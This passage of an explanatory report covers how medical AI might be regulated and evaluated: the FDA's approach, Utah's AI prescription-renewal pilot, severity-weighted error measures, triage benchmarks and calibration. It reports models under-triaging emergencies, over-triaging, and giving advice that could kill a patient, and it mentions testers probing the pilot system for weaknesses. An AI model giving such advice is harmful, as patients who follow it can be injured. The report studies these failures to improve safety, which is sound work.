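The maker would have to set its testing methods and pass marks in advance. The judges would have to be independent of both the maker and the developer of the underlying model. Another language model could act as a judge if it met the same condition.

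#### Supervised practice

Benchmarks cannot show how a device performs with real users, so the FDA would add what it calls clinical confirmation. It lists five methods, which become more rigorous and expose patients to more risk:

1. The maker runs the device on records of past patients.
2. The device runs alongside normal care, but nobody treating the patient sees its output. Developers call this shadow deployment.
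3. Trained actors play patients.
4. Clinicians judge the device's work on real cases.
5. Researchers follow patients forward in a prospective study, sometimes a randomised trial.

Not every device would need a prospective study. Skipping one is reasonable for a low-risk function, but the Kano study shows the risk of ending evaluation too early. A device could pass the first or fourth method because the notes look good, even if its advice did little for patients.

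#### The pass mark

Open-ended advice often has no single correct answer. In a paper quoted by Digital Health Insights, the FDA suggests comparing a device with the consensus of a qualified panel or with "a median clinician in practice". These standards may differ a lot. If the median clinician agreed with the panel in 80% of cases, a device that agreed in 82% would meet the median standard but still disagree with the panel in 18% of cases.

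The FDA is also considering other comparisons, according to Wilson Sonsini, another law firm. Testers might need to measure the doctor and the device together when a doctor uses the device. The FDA also asks whether the baseline should sometimes be a months-long wait for a specialist, or no treatment at all, where that is what patients now face.

#### Accepting more uncertainty before approval

In the most disputed part of the paper, the FDA asks whether it could accept more uncertainty about a device's benefits and risks at approval if the maker monitored the device closely afterwards. The maker might repeat the benchmarks on a schedule and after any change to the underlying model, have independent clinicians review samples of real conversations, and watch for gradual decline in performance.

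Innolitics, which sells services to device makers, strongly supports requiring less study before approval in exchange for more monitoring afterward. It argues that a study before approval tests one version of a product in one group of patients, and that the cost can bankrupt a small company before it earns anything. Monitoring can find failures that nobody predicted.

Monitoring is good at finding errors that are common and quickly visible, such as wrong unit conversions. But a missed cancer may take years to discover, and by then many patients may have received the same bad advice. Researchers have evaluated patient outcomes for very few existing AI devices. If the FDA lowers its standards for market entry, it will probably have to make later checks compulsory and specify in advance which results would take a product off the market.

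#### Reactions

The comment period closed on 19 October. In published responses, law firms and consultancies mostly welcomed the paper's direction but wanted more detail. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA does not say which generative tools count as medical devices, how much evidence each combination of autonomy and harm would require, or how its new scales fit the three existing risk classes. Covington also doubts that the agency intends to set a new standard of evidence, since most of the suggested methods have counterparts in ordinary device review.

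Formal rules may take years. The FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and its main guidance documents followed years later.

### Whether the FDA has already authorised a generative device

Reports differ on whether the FDA has authorised a generative AI device, mainly because they define such a device differently. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* concludes that the agency does not appear to have authorised one, and MedTech Dive reported that no device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way. Innolitics, however, cites UpDoc, which the FDA cleared through the 510(k) route on 23 December 2025. UpDoc includes a language model with a narrow role under a clinician's supervision.

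Innolitics itself says that UpDoc's language model handles the conversation while a fixed protocol operates behind it. The FDA has therefore cleared at least one product that contains a language model, but it has apparently not authorised any in which a generative model decides on care.

### Utah's prescription pilot

Utah went further than the FDA in January 2026, when it began a pilot in which an AI system from Doctronic renews prescriptions. State and federal laws do not technically let AI programs handle prescriptions, but Utah officials waived the requirements and the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene (Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026)). Such waivers last one to three years.

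*Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) describes a narrow program covering 192 drugs for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. The system can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed professional wrote the original. It may not start a new drug, change a treatment or handle controlled substances, and the company also excluded injections. Patients confirm that they are in Utah and answer medical questions. The software checks their prescription history and either recommends renewal or passes the case to a doctor.

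Even a routine prescription renewal can do harm. A woman who becomes pregnant should stop taking ACE inhibitors, a common type of blood pressure drug, but a system that failed to ask about pregnancy might renew them.

#### Human review and insurance

In the pilot's first phase, a doctor must authorise every renewal. Doctronic told Fortune (2026) that doctors would review the first 250 renewals in each category of drug, after which the AI could process renewals in that category on its own and the company would check a random 10%. Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* gives a different account, in which doctors review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards.

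Neither a review of 250 renewals nor a random 10% sample is large enough to rule out rare errors. If doctors found no dangerous mistakes in the 250, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The 10% sample would reveal rare errors only slowly. If the system made one dangerous mistake in every 1,000 renewals, it would make about ten in 10,000, and the sample would have roughly a 35% chance of missing them all.

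Doctronic has bought malpractice insurance for the AI and says the policy holds it to the same legal standards as a doctor. Michelle Mello, a law professor at Stanford, says in the law school's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* that no court has yet decided whether the company would be responsible in the way a prescribing doctor is.

#### Results so far

Before the launch, Doctronic told the state that its AI had matched physicians' treatment plans 99.2% of the time. *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that the figure comes from the company's own review of 500 urgent-care cases. It is therefore weak evidence of how well the AI handles renewals.

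In May, the state published results from the pilot's first five months. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives the main percentages, shown below as counts per 1,000 requests.

| AI's decision | Doctors' view | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew (720) | First doctor agreed | 655 |
| | First doctor wanted more information, second accepted the renewal | 43 |
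| | Neither doctor accepted it on the information gathered | 22 |
| Pass to a doctor (280) | Doctor agreed | 193 |
| | Doctor thought the AI was too cautious | 87 |

These are fairly good results for a first version, but they probably make the system look better than it is. The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and the sample was small. A second doctor looked at the renewals the first had questioned, but apparently not at those the first had approved, so this second review could only raise the agreement rate. The reviewers also relied on information the AI had gathered, and might not have known what it had failed to ask. Utah has since begun an independent review.

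Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, said the company could adjust the system to approve more renewals, given how often doctors found it too cautious. That would spare some patients a delay but might also increase the number of renewals that no doctor would accept. The company would then need to measure the error rate again.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status report from about three months into the pilot, recorded no serious safety incidents. Outside testers who deliberately tried to misuse the system found weaknesses, but the office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefit. Matt Pavelle, a co-founder of Doctronic, argues that failure to take prescribed medicine causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States, and that about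 30% of the problem comes from difficulty getting the prescription. Nobody has shown how many of those deaths automated renewals would prevent.

#### Criticism and expansion

In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board called on the state to suspend the pilot immediately. Its members had learned of the pilot only after it went live. The state replied that a human physician was still reviewing every recommendation (ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot's renewal recommendations*), and it later set up a joint working group with the board.

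The reply answers the immediate safety concern, but it also means that the pilot program has not yet tested renewals without a doctor's approval. Doctors were still approving every renewal seven months after the launch, according to Fierce Healthcare.

Mello considers most of the drugs low-risk and worries more about how quickly one permission leads to others. By October, Utah had pilots with three more companies (Legion, Nolla and August AI), and two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, had joined (Bruce 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*).

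Utah's scheme resembles the supervised part of clinical licensing, but it lacks the common examination that Bergman and colleagues want every system to pass. The body that licenses Utah's doctors had no say before the scheme began. Bressman, who supports licensing, told Penn LDI that states experimenting with licensing should set clear standards "rather than letting model developers set the terms".

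### How far the comparison with doctors holds

An examination works for doctors partly because people with advanced skills usually have the basic ones too. Someone who can answer hard questions about heart failure has almost certainly learned to recognise a patient who is struggling to breathe. Examiners can leave many basic skills untested because doctors have already learned them in medical school and ordinary life.

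BOC's *AI and Healthcare Regulation in 2026* (2026), a conference presentation from the body that certifies athletic trainers in the United States, cites OpenEvidence's report that its medical search tool scored 100% on USMLE-style questions. If products already score that well, a pass mark at the human median will exclude few of them, and some that would do badly with patients will pass. A model's training data may also have included the questions or close copies of them.

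Supporters reply that they never meant the examination to be sufficient, and that the supervised period is there to catch a system that scores well but practises badly. Testers can also run software, unlike a person, through 10,000 simulated consultations in a night, change one detail at a time and repeat the whole exercise the next day. Independent organisations could keep the questions secret, an option the FDA raises. These are good answers if the supervised period is long enough and the reviewers see the patients as well as the notes.

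Licensing also relies on the holder staying much the same. A doctor's competence rarely changes within a few days, but a supplier could replace a language model over a weekend. The yearly retests in Bressman and colleagues' scheme would catch the change, but perhaps months too late. The FDA's idea of repeating the benchmarks whenever the underlying model changes is better. Innolitics advises makers to go further and negotiate contracts that fix the model's version and require notice of any update. The licence would then apply to one version, and a new version would have to pass the tests before patients used it.

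An AI system's performance can decline even if its software doesn't change. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* lists changes in patients, medical practice and equipment among the causes. A system may also perform worse in a new hospital from the first day. Bergman cites the Epic Sepsis Model, which many US hospitals used to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When University of Michigan researchers tested it on their own patients in 2021, it missed two-thirds of those who developed sepsis. Bergman and Bressman therefore want each hospital to test a licensed system on its own patients.

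Discipline raises a different problem, because the threat of losing a licence gives a doctor a personal reason to take care with each patient but gives software none. The usual reply is that a suspension would end the company's income from the product. This gives the company a reason to design and test carefully, but it does not give the system a reason to look again at a puzzling case.

Suspension would also work differently. When a board suspends a doctor, that doctor's patients have to find another, but suspending a model that 2,000 clinics relied on would remove it from all of them at once, including clinics with no physician to take over. The board could stop a shared fault everywhere in a day, which is an advantage over disciplining doctors one at a time, though it might hesitate to disrupt care for so many patients. A licence for autonomous work should therefore require a plan for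 treating patients while the system is off.

Existing boards may lack the authority to license AI systems. According to the BOC presentation, a board has authority over the professional who uses a tool, but its authority over the tool itself depends on statute. Where boards lack that authority, legislatures would have to grant it first. The boards would also need staff who could judge software.

Pilot licensing may be a better model for AI than medical licensing. A US medical licence generally covers the whole of medicine, and doctors can usually renew it by completing continuing education, without another examination. An airline pilot needs a separate rating for each type of aircraft and must regularly pass checks in a simulator, where instructors can stage emergencies that the pilot may never meet in service. A similar AI licence would cover one version of a system for one kind of work,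 and the system would have to handle simulated emergencies to keep the licence.

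## How the severity of errors should limit their number

Because an accuracy rate counts trivial and fatal errors alike, the more accurate of two systems can also be the more dangerous.

Suppose a hospital group is choosing between two systems that recommend treatment, and either would advise on 100,000 patients. System A errs in 4% of cases, and 1 in 100 of its errors is severe. System B errs in 2% of cases, but 1 in 10 of its errors is severe.

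| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 96% | 98% |
| All errors | 4,000 | 2,000 |
| Mild errors | 3,960 | 1,800 |
| Severe errors | 40 | 200 |

System B makes half as many errors as System A but severely harms five times as many patients. Choosing System A means accepting 2,160 extra mild errors to avoid 160 severe ones, or 13.5 for each severe error avoided. That is a good trade if a mild error means a few days of itching and a severe one means a stroke, but it may be a bad one if "severe" only means a night in hospital for observation.

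A real trial found a similar gap between ordinary and severe errors. In BIDMC's *Better Together* (2025), doctors planned care for hypothetical patients, some with help from the chatbot GPT-4. Reviewers judged that 3.7% of the answers from doctors with the chatbot could cause mild to moderate harm, compared with 5.3% of those from doctors without it. The potential for severe harm was nearly the same in both groups.

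Small tests make the problem worse. In a test of 100 cases, System A would make 0.04 severe errors on average and System B 0.2, so probably neither would make any, and System B would score higher on accuracy. To show with 95% confidence that severe errors occur in fewer than 0.04% of cases, a tester would need about 7,500 cases without a severe error.

### The break-even rule

Suppose a correct action gains a patient *B*, an error costs the patient *H*, and the probability of an error is *p*. The average result of acting is (1 − *p*)*B* − *pH*. Acting is better than doing nothing when this is above zero, which means that *B* must be greater than *p*(*B* + *H*). The action is therefore worthwhile only when

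*p* < *B*/(*B* + *H*).

The table measures gains and losses in days of healthy life, using invented figures.

| Situation | *B* | *H* | Error probability must be below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment saves 10 days of illness; an error causes 5 days of side effects | 10 | 5 | 67% |
| Treatment saves 10 days of illness; an error kills someone with 30 years to live | 10 | 10,950 | 0.09%, or about 1 in 1,100 |
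| Treatment saves a life of 30 years; an error ends one | 10,950 | 10,950 | 50% |

The last row explains why doctors give dangerous drugs to people who would otherwise die. The limits for aviation's failure classes, by contrast, don't take benefit into account.

Given the figures in the first two rows, if every severe error were fatal, System A's patients would gain about 5 days each on average. System B's patients would lose about 12 days each, so they would be better off with no treatment even though the system is right 98% of the time.

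In practice, *B* and *H* should measure the difference from the care patients would otherwise get. A hospital could also apply the rule patient by patient if it could trust the system's confidence scores.

The rule adds up gains and losses as though one person received them all. A fast but careless scan reader might give thousands of people their results a day earlier and miss a few cancers. The total could be positive, but the people whose cancers were missed would be harmed for everyone else's convenience. Consent matters for the same reason. A patient can accept a 1 in 1,000 risk of death for an operation they want, but nobody asks people on the ground whether they accept the risk from an aircraft overhead.

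The rule also leaves out whether an error can be reversed. A doctor who prescribes the wrong tablet can stop it when a blood test looks odd, but a surgeon can't put back a healthy kidney removed by mistake. When nobody is sure how large *H* is, a reversible action leaves time to find out. The rule also treats 1,000 deaths in one disaster as equal to 1,000 separate deaths, though many people and regulators would go further to prevent the disaster.

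### Missed emergencies and needless referrals

Triage means deciding how urgently a patient needs care. Under-triage sends emergency patients to slower care, and over-triage sends patients to faster care than they need. Over-triage also does harm because it fills emergency departments, which makes heart attack patients wait longer, and exposes healthy people to scans and procedures.

A system that sent everyone to hospital would never miss an emergency. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, half of the 50 cases needed immediate emergency care, so such a system would have been right half the time. The six models in the study were right 89% of the time, an improvement of only 39 percentage points.

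Without a better model, a developer can reduce missed emergencies only by accepting more needless referrals. *MedSafe-Dx v0.3* (2026), a benchmark from the clinical software company Cortico, measures both. Twenty models read summaries of 900 synthetic patients and decided which patients to escalate (send on for prompt attention). The benchmark gives 7 penalty points for missing a serious case and 1 for escalating a harmless one. The results below are for three of the models, per 100 serious and 100 harmless cases. The totals omit a smaller penalty for naming the wrong danger.

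| Model | Serious cases missed | Harmless cases escalated | Total if both cost 1 | Total if a miss costs 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1.9 | 27.7 | 29.6 | 41.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.0 | 40.4 | 42.4 | 54.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.0 | 16.9 | 31.9 | 121.9 |

Haiku scores better than GPT-5.2 when both errors count equally, but much worse when a miss counts seven times as much as the other error. Claude Opus 5.5 had the best overall score of the 20 models, but its lead over the next four, including GPT-6 Astra, could be due to chance.

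Under the break-even rule, a cost ratio of 7 to 1 means sending a patient home only if the chance of serious illness is below 1 in 8. Few doctors would send home someone with a 10% chance of a heart attack, so the ratio looks much too low for the worst conditions. Cortico calls the ratio provisional. It comes from the error rates that triage services tolerate, roughly 5% under-triage and 35% over-triage, and does not measure harm.

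The choice of ratio matters even more where serious illness is rare. If only 1 in 100 callers to an advice line were seriously ill, then among 100,000 callers Opus would catch 131 more serious cases than Haiku and escalate 10,692 more harmless ones, or about 82 needless referrals for each extra serious case caught. At a ratio of 7 to 1, which treats a missed serious case as 7 times as bad as a needless referral, Haiku would be the better choice. A doctor who sends patients home only when the risk is below 1% is in effect using a ratio of 99 to 1, and at that ratio Opus is the better choice.

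Some developers set separate limits for the two errors in advance. *Patient-Facing AI System for Symptom Guidance Using Simulated Encounters and Physician Review* reports a test that allowed at most 5% under-triage of urgent cases but 30% over-triage. To pass, the whole margin of error around each rate had to lie below its limit. The assistant gave the right level of care in about 84% of 770 cases and over-triaged 11.0%, but it failed because it under-triaged 28 of the 406 urgent cases, or 6.9%.

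### The NOHARM benchmark

In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) tested how much harm a model's advice could do if someone followed it exactly. They took 100 questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford and altered details to protect the patients. For these cases, they listed 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug. Three physicians rated each action on a nine-point scale, from actions that could cause severe harm if taken to actions that could cause severe harm if omitted.

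In one case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma has had a dangerous reaction to an infusion of the cancer drug nivolumab. Her next dose is due in two weeks, and she wants to continue. GPT-5.5 advised holding the dose and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro advised going ahead with a slower infusion and other drugs to prevent a reaction. Both answers are fluent and organised, but following the second could kill her.

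In the 2026 version of the study, GPT-5.5 did best among widely used general models, with a potential for severe harm in 8.9% of cases, and Llama 4 Maverick did worst, with 24.5% (Klaus and MacCarthy, 2026, *Millions Ask Chatbots About Their Health. Too Many Answers Could Hurt Them*). Specialised medical tools did better. The publisher AMBOSS reports 2.9% for its own product, LiSA, the lowest rate of any system. It also reports that doing nothing carried a potential for severe harm in 37% of cases.

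The benchmark has since covered newer general models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. Phull (2026) writes in *Doximity Outranks Frontier Models in Independent Stanford-Harvard Study of Clinical AI Safety* that his company's medical tool outperformed both, but he does not give their error rates.

The cases were hard enough for a doctor to ask a specialist, and each answer was scored as if it were the complete plan. The percentages therefore do not mean that one in ten patients who consult GPT-5.5 is severely harmed, although Klaus and MacCarthy treat the results as a public health alarm. In the first version of the study, 77% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to suggest a crucial test. A doctor reading the advice might order that test anyway, but a patient reading it alone probably would not know to ask for it.

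Wu and colleagues also scored ten internal medicine physicians on 30 of the cases in the first version. The physicians could search the internet and medical references but could not use AI. On a safety score that gives more weight to worse harms, the best model scored 9.7 points higher than the physicians, who scored 19.2 points higher than the weakest models. This supports using a good model over a generalist without AI for such questions, and it supports keeping weak models away from patients just as strongly. However, ten physicians is a small sample.

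### The triage test of ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for medical questions, in January 2026. Within days, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues had tested it on 60 written cases (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, 2026). Each case had 16 versions, which varied the patient's race and sex, obstacles to getting care, and whether, for example, someone had played down the symptoms. The chatbot had to choose between staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks or within 24 to 48 hours, and going to the emergency department.

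It under-triaged in 33 of 64 responses to emergencies (52%). It also over-triaged in 83 of 128 responses to cases that needed only home care, though it sent none of these cases to the emergency department. When a friend or relative downplayed the symptoms, borderline cases were more likely to get a different recommendation, often a less urgent one.

The 52% under-triage rate comes from only two conditions. ChatGPT Health under-triaged an asthma attack in 28 of 32 responses and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, in 5 of 32. In a separate check, it recognised stroke, meningitis and two other textbook emergencies in all 128 responses. Pooling the two sets would lower the rate to 17%, but it would also hide how often the chatbot failed on asthma, and its accuracy on strokes does not help a patient having an asthma attack.

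The test also covered a banner that directs suicidal users to a crisis line. For one patient who had thought about taking pills, the banner appeared in all 16 versions of the case without laboratory results but in none of the 16 with normal results, even though normal blood tests do not make an overdose less likely.

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave the same 60 cases to six general models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The format of the answer made a large difference on the emergencies:

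| Question and answer | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|
| Original wording, with a choice of four letters | 17% |
| Patient's own style of wording, with a free answer | 50% |
| Patient's own style of wording, with a choice of four letters | 21% |

The free answers that counted as failures told the patient to seek care the same day, often adding that they should go to the emergency department if a glucose or ketone reading was high. The scoring put this advice in the 24-to-48-hour category. A physician who reviewed 23 free answers rated 20 safe. The 52% is therefore a poor estimate of how often chatbots endanger people with emergencies. However, even the newer models usually failed to send the asthma patient to the emergency department when the patient reported only symptoms.

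Ramaswamy and colleagues write that no experienced clinician would delay the cases the chatbot in their study missed. Neither study tested this claim by having practising doctors or advice-line nurses triage the cases under the same conditions. The physician in the second study did not agree that the emergency department was the only defensible answer for the asthma attack.

Another 2026 test, *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, counted severe under-triage separately in each model's 150 answers to questions about breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 made 7 under-triage errors, 2 of them severe, and Grok 4.1 made 20, 8 of them severe. The differences in severe errors between models could easily be due to chance, the usual problem with tests of this size.

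Results from real patients are more reassuring. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, found under-triage rates between 2% and 17.2%, and no study that attributed a serious adverse event to AI. In the study with the highest rate, reviewers found no threat to patient safety in the 21 critical assessments they examined. Under-triage creates a risk of harm but does not always lead to it, because a patient who gets worse may still seek help in time.

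### When one model repeats its mistake everywhere

Different doctors tend to make different mistakes. One may overlook a fracture because she is tired and another because he was trained badly, so when one misses a fracture, the other has a fair chance of seeing it. If each misses 10% of fractures independently, both will miss the same one only 1% of the time. Two copies of a model that misses 10% will both miss the same one nearly 10% of the time, because they make nearly identical mistakes.

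The asthma case is such a common-mode error. ChatGPT Health gave the same wrong level of urgency 28 times out of 32, even when the patient's race, sex and circumstances were changed. Thousands of people having similar attacks could get the same advice on the same night.

Doctors make shared errors too, so the difference between scattered and shared errors is one of degree. For decades, many advised parents to lay babies on their fronts to sleep, which raised the risk of cot death. Models from different companies also make partly different mistakes. When Wu and colleagues had one model review another's answer, the result scored 2.6 points higher on average than when a model reviewed its own. A hospital that wants an automated second opinion should therefore buy it from a different supplier.

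An average does not show how concentrated the harm is. Imagine 1,000 hospitals in two situations. In one, each hospital uses its own methods and has a separate 1% chance each year of an error that kills one patient. In the other, they all use the same model, which has a 1% chance each year of a faulty update that kills one patient in every hospital.

| | Separate errors | Shared model |
|---|---|---|
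| Expected deaths per year | 10 | 10 |
| Typical year | About 10 deaths | None |
| Bad year | More than 20 deaths, with a chance below 0.2% | 1,000 deaths, with a chance of 1% |

The break-even rule counts a death in a disaster the same as a death that happens separately. One argument for counting them equally is that each death is as bad for the victim and the family whether or not others die that day. A regulator who pays extra to prevent deaths in disasters will also have less to spend on preventing other deaths. But a disaster does damage beyond the deaths themselves. Patients may stop trusting hospitals, and there is no unaffected hospital to take over. These effects justify some extra caution about the shared model, though how much is a matter of judgement.

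Hospitals can reduce the worst case without giving up the model. If ten of them tried each update first, a fault that staff noticed quickly, such as a wrong dose that makes patients collapse within hours, would kill 10 people instead of 1,000. These trials would do little to limit slower harms such as missed cancers.

Losing a shared system can cause serious disruption even if the system never gives a wrong answer. On 13 November, for example, a network fault, not AI, led the FAA to stop departures nationwide. The fault disrupted communications at 17 air traffic centres, and airlines cancelled about 12,462 flights that day, though not all because of the stop, according to EconoTimes' *FAA Network Instability Disrupts 17 Centers, Prompts Nationwide Ground Stop* (2026).

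The failure was expensive, but the FAA noticed it and could ground aircraft as a precaution. Hospitals that depended on one AI model would have a harder time if it went down, because stroke patients can't wait for treatment. A model that kept running but gave wrong answers would be worse, because nobody would know to stop using it.

### Who decides what counts as severe

Critics of weighting errors by harm say that severity is a matter of opinion, so testers can choose the winner by setting the weights. The benchmarks provide evidence for this. When Cortico checked its old labels for which patients were seriously ill, 37 of 142 disagreed with a reference based on medical literature, mostly because the labels gave everyone with a condition the same severity. AI models wrote that reference, and some of them were also being tested.

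NOHARM's figures also changed between versions. In the first version, offering only reassurance could cause severe harm in about 29% of cases, compared with 37% for doing nothing in the 2026 version. Llama 4 Maverick went from a statistical tie for the lowest rate to the worst result among the widely used models. The risk of doing nothing does not rise in a few months, so much of the change in the figures probably came from changes to the test.

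Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their ratings are subjective and come mainly from specialists at academic hospitals. To limit the subjectivity, they counted an error as severe only if all three raters called it severe. On actions that were clearly appropriate or inappropriate, the three ratings fell within a three-point range 95.5% of the time. Doctors therefore agree fairly well about individual actions, but they have much less basis for saying how many mild errors equal one severe error. The researchers chose NOHARM's weights of 1, 8 and 24 for mild, moderate and severe harms because the ranking of models stayed stable around those values.

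Plain accuracy still involves a judgement about severity, since it gives a rash and a death the same weight of 1, which hardly anyone would defend. A tester can publish the number of errors in each severity class and check whether the choice of system changes across the weights that reasonable people might propose. With a weight of 24 for severe errors, System A from the opening example has a total harm of 4,920 and System B has 6,600. With a weight of 8, System B has the lower total harm, at 3,400 compared with 4,280. System A has the lower total at any weight above 13.5, so people can agree on it whether they think a severe error is 20 times or 2,000 times as bad as a mild one.

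Patients should help set the weights, because they bear the harm and may see it differently from the doctors who rate it. A violinist, for example, would disagree with a specialist who classed lasting numbness in a fingertip as mild.

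## Whether AI failures can be predicted

Predictability is how well people can tell in advance when, where and how a system will fail. It matters because a wrong answer does less harm if someone knows to check it. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue that people are better off with a system whose failures they can anticipate than with one that has fewer failures but gives no sign of them beforehand, though in an appendix they call predictable failure only "often preferable". They take the idea from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, where engineers design safe modes for uncertain situations. Their experiments measure predictability but do not test whether it matters more than a lower error rate.

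### When a warning is worth more than accuracy

Imagine two systems that each handle 10,000 cases. The first errs in 5% of them and flags 90% of its errors for review, along with 10% of its correct answers. The second errs in 2% of them but flags nothing.

| | Flagging system | Silent system |
|---|---|---|
| All errors | 500 | 200 |
| Errors flagged | 450 | 0 |
| Correct answers flagged | 950 | 0 |
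| Cases sent for review | 1,400 | 0 |
| Errors that pass without a flag | 50 | 200 |

The flagging system errs more than twice as often as the other system, but if reviewers correct every flagged error, its errors affect a quarter as many patients. This requires 1,400 reviews, or about nine for each of the 150 errors avoided. At ten minutes each, the reviews would take 233 hours.

If the same reviewers checked 1,400 of the silent system's cases at random, they would expect to find only 28 of its 200 errors. About 32% of the flagged cases contain an error, compared with 2% of randomly chosen ones.

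The silent system is still better if reviewers miss too many of the flagged errors. If they correct a share *r* of them, the flagging system leaves 500 − 450*r* errors, which is below 200 only when *r* is more than two-thirds. Reviewers can also make correct answers wrong. If they did this to 5% of the 950 correct answers they saw, they would have to correct more than 77% of the flagged errors for the flagging system to leave fewer errors than the silent one.

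A flag is also of little use when nobody can act on it. A collision-avoidance system has seconds to respond, and a clinic without a doctor has nobody to review 1,400 flagged cases. Unless the system has a safe default, such as sending the patient to hospital, its users face 500 errors, compared with 200 from the silent system. Even when people can act on the flags, the flagging system does more harm if its 50 unflagged errors are on average more than four times as harmful as the silent system's errors.

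Buyers also need evidence that the system flags 90% of its errors. In a test of 1,000 cases, it would make about 50 errors. If it flagged 45 of them, the true rate could be anywhere from about 78% to 97%, so between 16 and 109 errors in 10,000 cases might pass unflagged. In this example, even 109 is fewer than the silent system would leave unflagged, but a smaller test might not show which system is better.

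### Consistency across repeated runs

Some AI systems give different answers when someone runs the same task again. To measure this, Rabanser and colleagues ran each task several times and scored it as

consistency = (2*p* − 1)²,

where *p* is the share of runs that succeeded. They then averaged the scores over all tasks. A task that succeeds in all five runs scores 1, and so does a task that fails in all five. One that succeeds in three runs out of five scores 0.04.

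Two systems can have the same accuracy but very different consistency. If one always solves the same 60 tasks out of 100, its users can learn which tasks to give it. If the other has a 60% chance of solving each task on every attempt, its users can't learn this, and its chance of solving a given task five times in a row is 0.6⁵, or about 8%.

A hospital could run a model several times on each case and flag any case where the answers differ. This would catch errors that vary between runs but miss those the model repeats. For example, ChatGPT Health underestimated the asthma attack so often that most reruns would have given the same wrong answer.

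### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is the match between a system's stated confidence and how often it is right. When a well-calibrated model gives 80% confidence, it should be right about 80% of the time. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). Testers sort *N* answers into bands by confidence and calculate

ECE = Σ (*n*/*N*) × |accuracy − average confidence|,

where *n* is the number of answers in a band and the sum runs over all the bands. Suppose a model gives 100 answers at 90% confidence, of which 80 are right, and another 100 at 60% confidence, of which 65 are right. The gaps are 10 and 5 points, so the ECE is 7.5 points, or 0.075.

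Good calibration does not guarantee a useful warning. A model that is right 70% of the time and attaches 70% confidence to every answer has an ECE of zero, but its confidence does not help a doctor decide which answers to check. That requires discrimination, meaning that the model's confidence is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. To measure discrimination, testers pair every right answer with every wrong one and calculate the share of pairs in which the right answer has the higher confidence, counting ties as half. The result, known as AUROC, is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for chance. The flagging system in the example scores 0.90.

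The Brier score combines both properties. It is the average of (*c* − *y*)², where *c* is the stated confidence and *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. The model that always gives 70% scores 0.21. A model with the same accuracy that gives 95% for its right answers and 30% for its wrong ones scores about 0.03.

The Brier score and expected calibration error (ECE) can rank the same models differently. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Multimodal Large Language Models*, a study of blistering diseases of the mouth, Claude had a better Brier score than Gemini (0.047 against 0.056) but a worse ECE (0.251 against 0.083). A company could therefore publish only the measure that made its product look better.

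### Abstaining below a threshold

A system abstains when it withholds an answer because its confidence is too low. Under the break-even rule for severe errors, a well-calibrated system should act only when its confidence is above *H*/(*B* + *H*), where *B* is the benefit of a correct action and *H* is the harm from an error. This threshold is 99.9% for the treatment that prevents ten days of illness but shortens life by 30 years if it is wrong. To show with 95% confidence that the system is safe enough to act on answers above the threshold, testers would need about 3,300 such answers without a fatal error.

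A higher threshold lets fewer errors through but also withholds more correct answers. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) therefore recommends publishing abstention rates beside accuracy, because 85% accuracy means something different when a model declines 5% of questions than when it declines 40%. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) points out that most tests reward a guess more than an admission of ignorance, which may encourage overconfidence when developers train models to score well.

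### The agent reliability study

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University applied these measures to AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks in several steps using tools such as a web browser or a database. They divided reliability into four dimensions:

- Consistency is similar behaviour on repeated runs, including similar steps and costs as well as similar outcomes.
- Robustness is the share of normal accuracy that remains after tools fail, data formats change or users reword their instructions.
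- Predictability covers calibration, discrimination and the Brier score.
- Safety depends on how often an agent breaks a rule and how much harm the breach could do.

The researchers left safety out of the overall score, because an average could hide a rare disaster.

The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 research questions that require browsing the web and working with files. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, and the researchers used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because the other 24 contained errors. They ran every task five times, and after each task they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100.

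Neither benchmark tests medical care or flying; the airline tasks involve refunds and bookings. The results can suggest which properties of AI agents are improving, but they don't give error rates for a hospital or a cockpit.

Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's website, publishes figures for each model. The airline results for Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 show that the measures improved unevenly.

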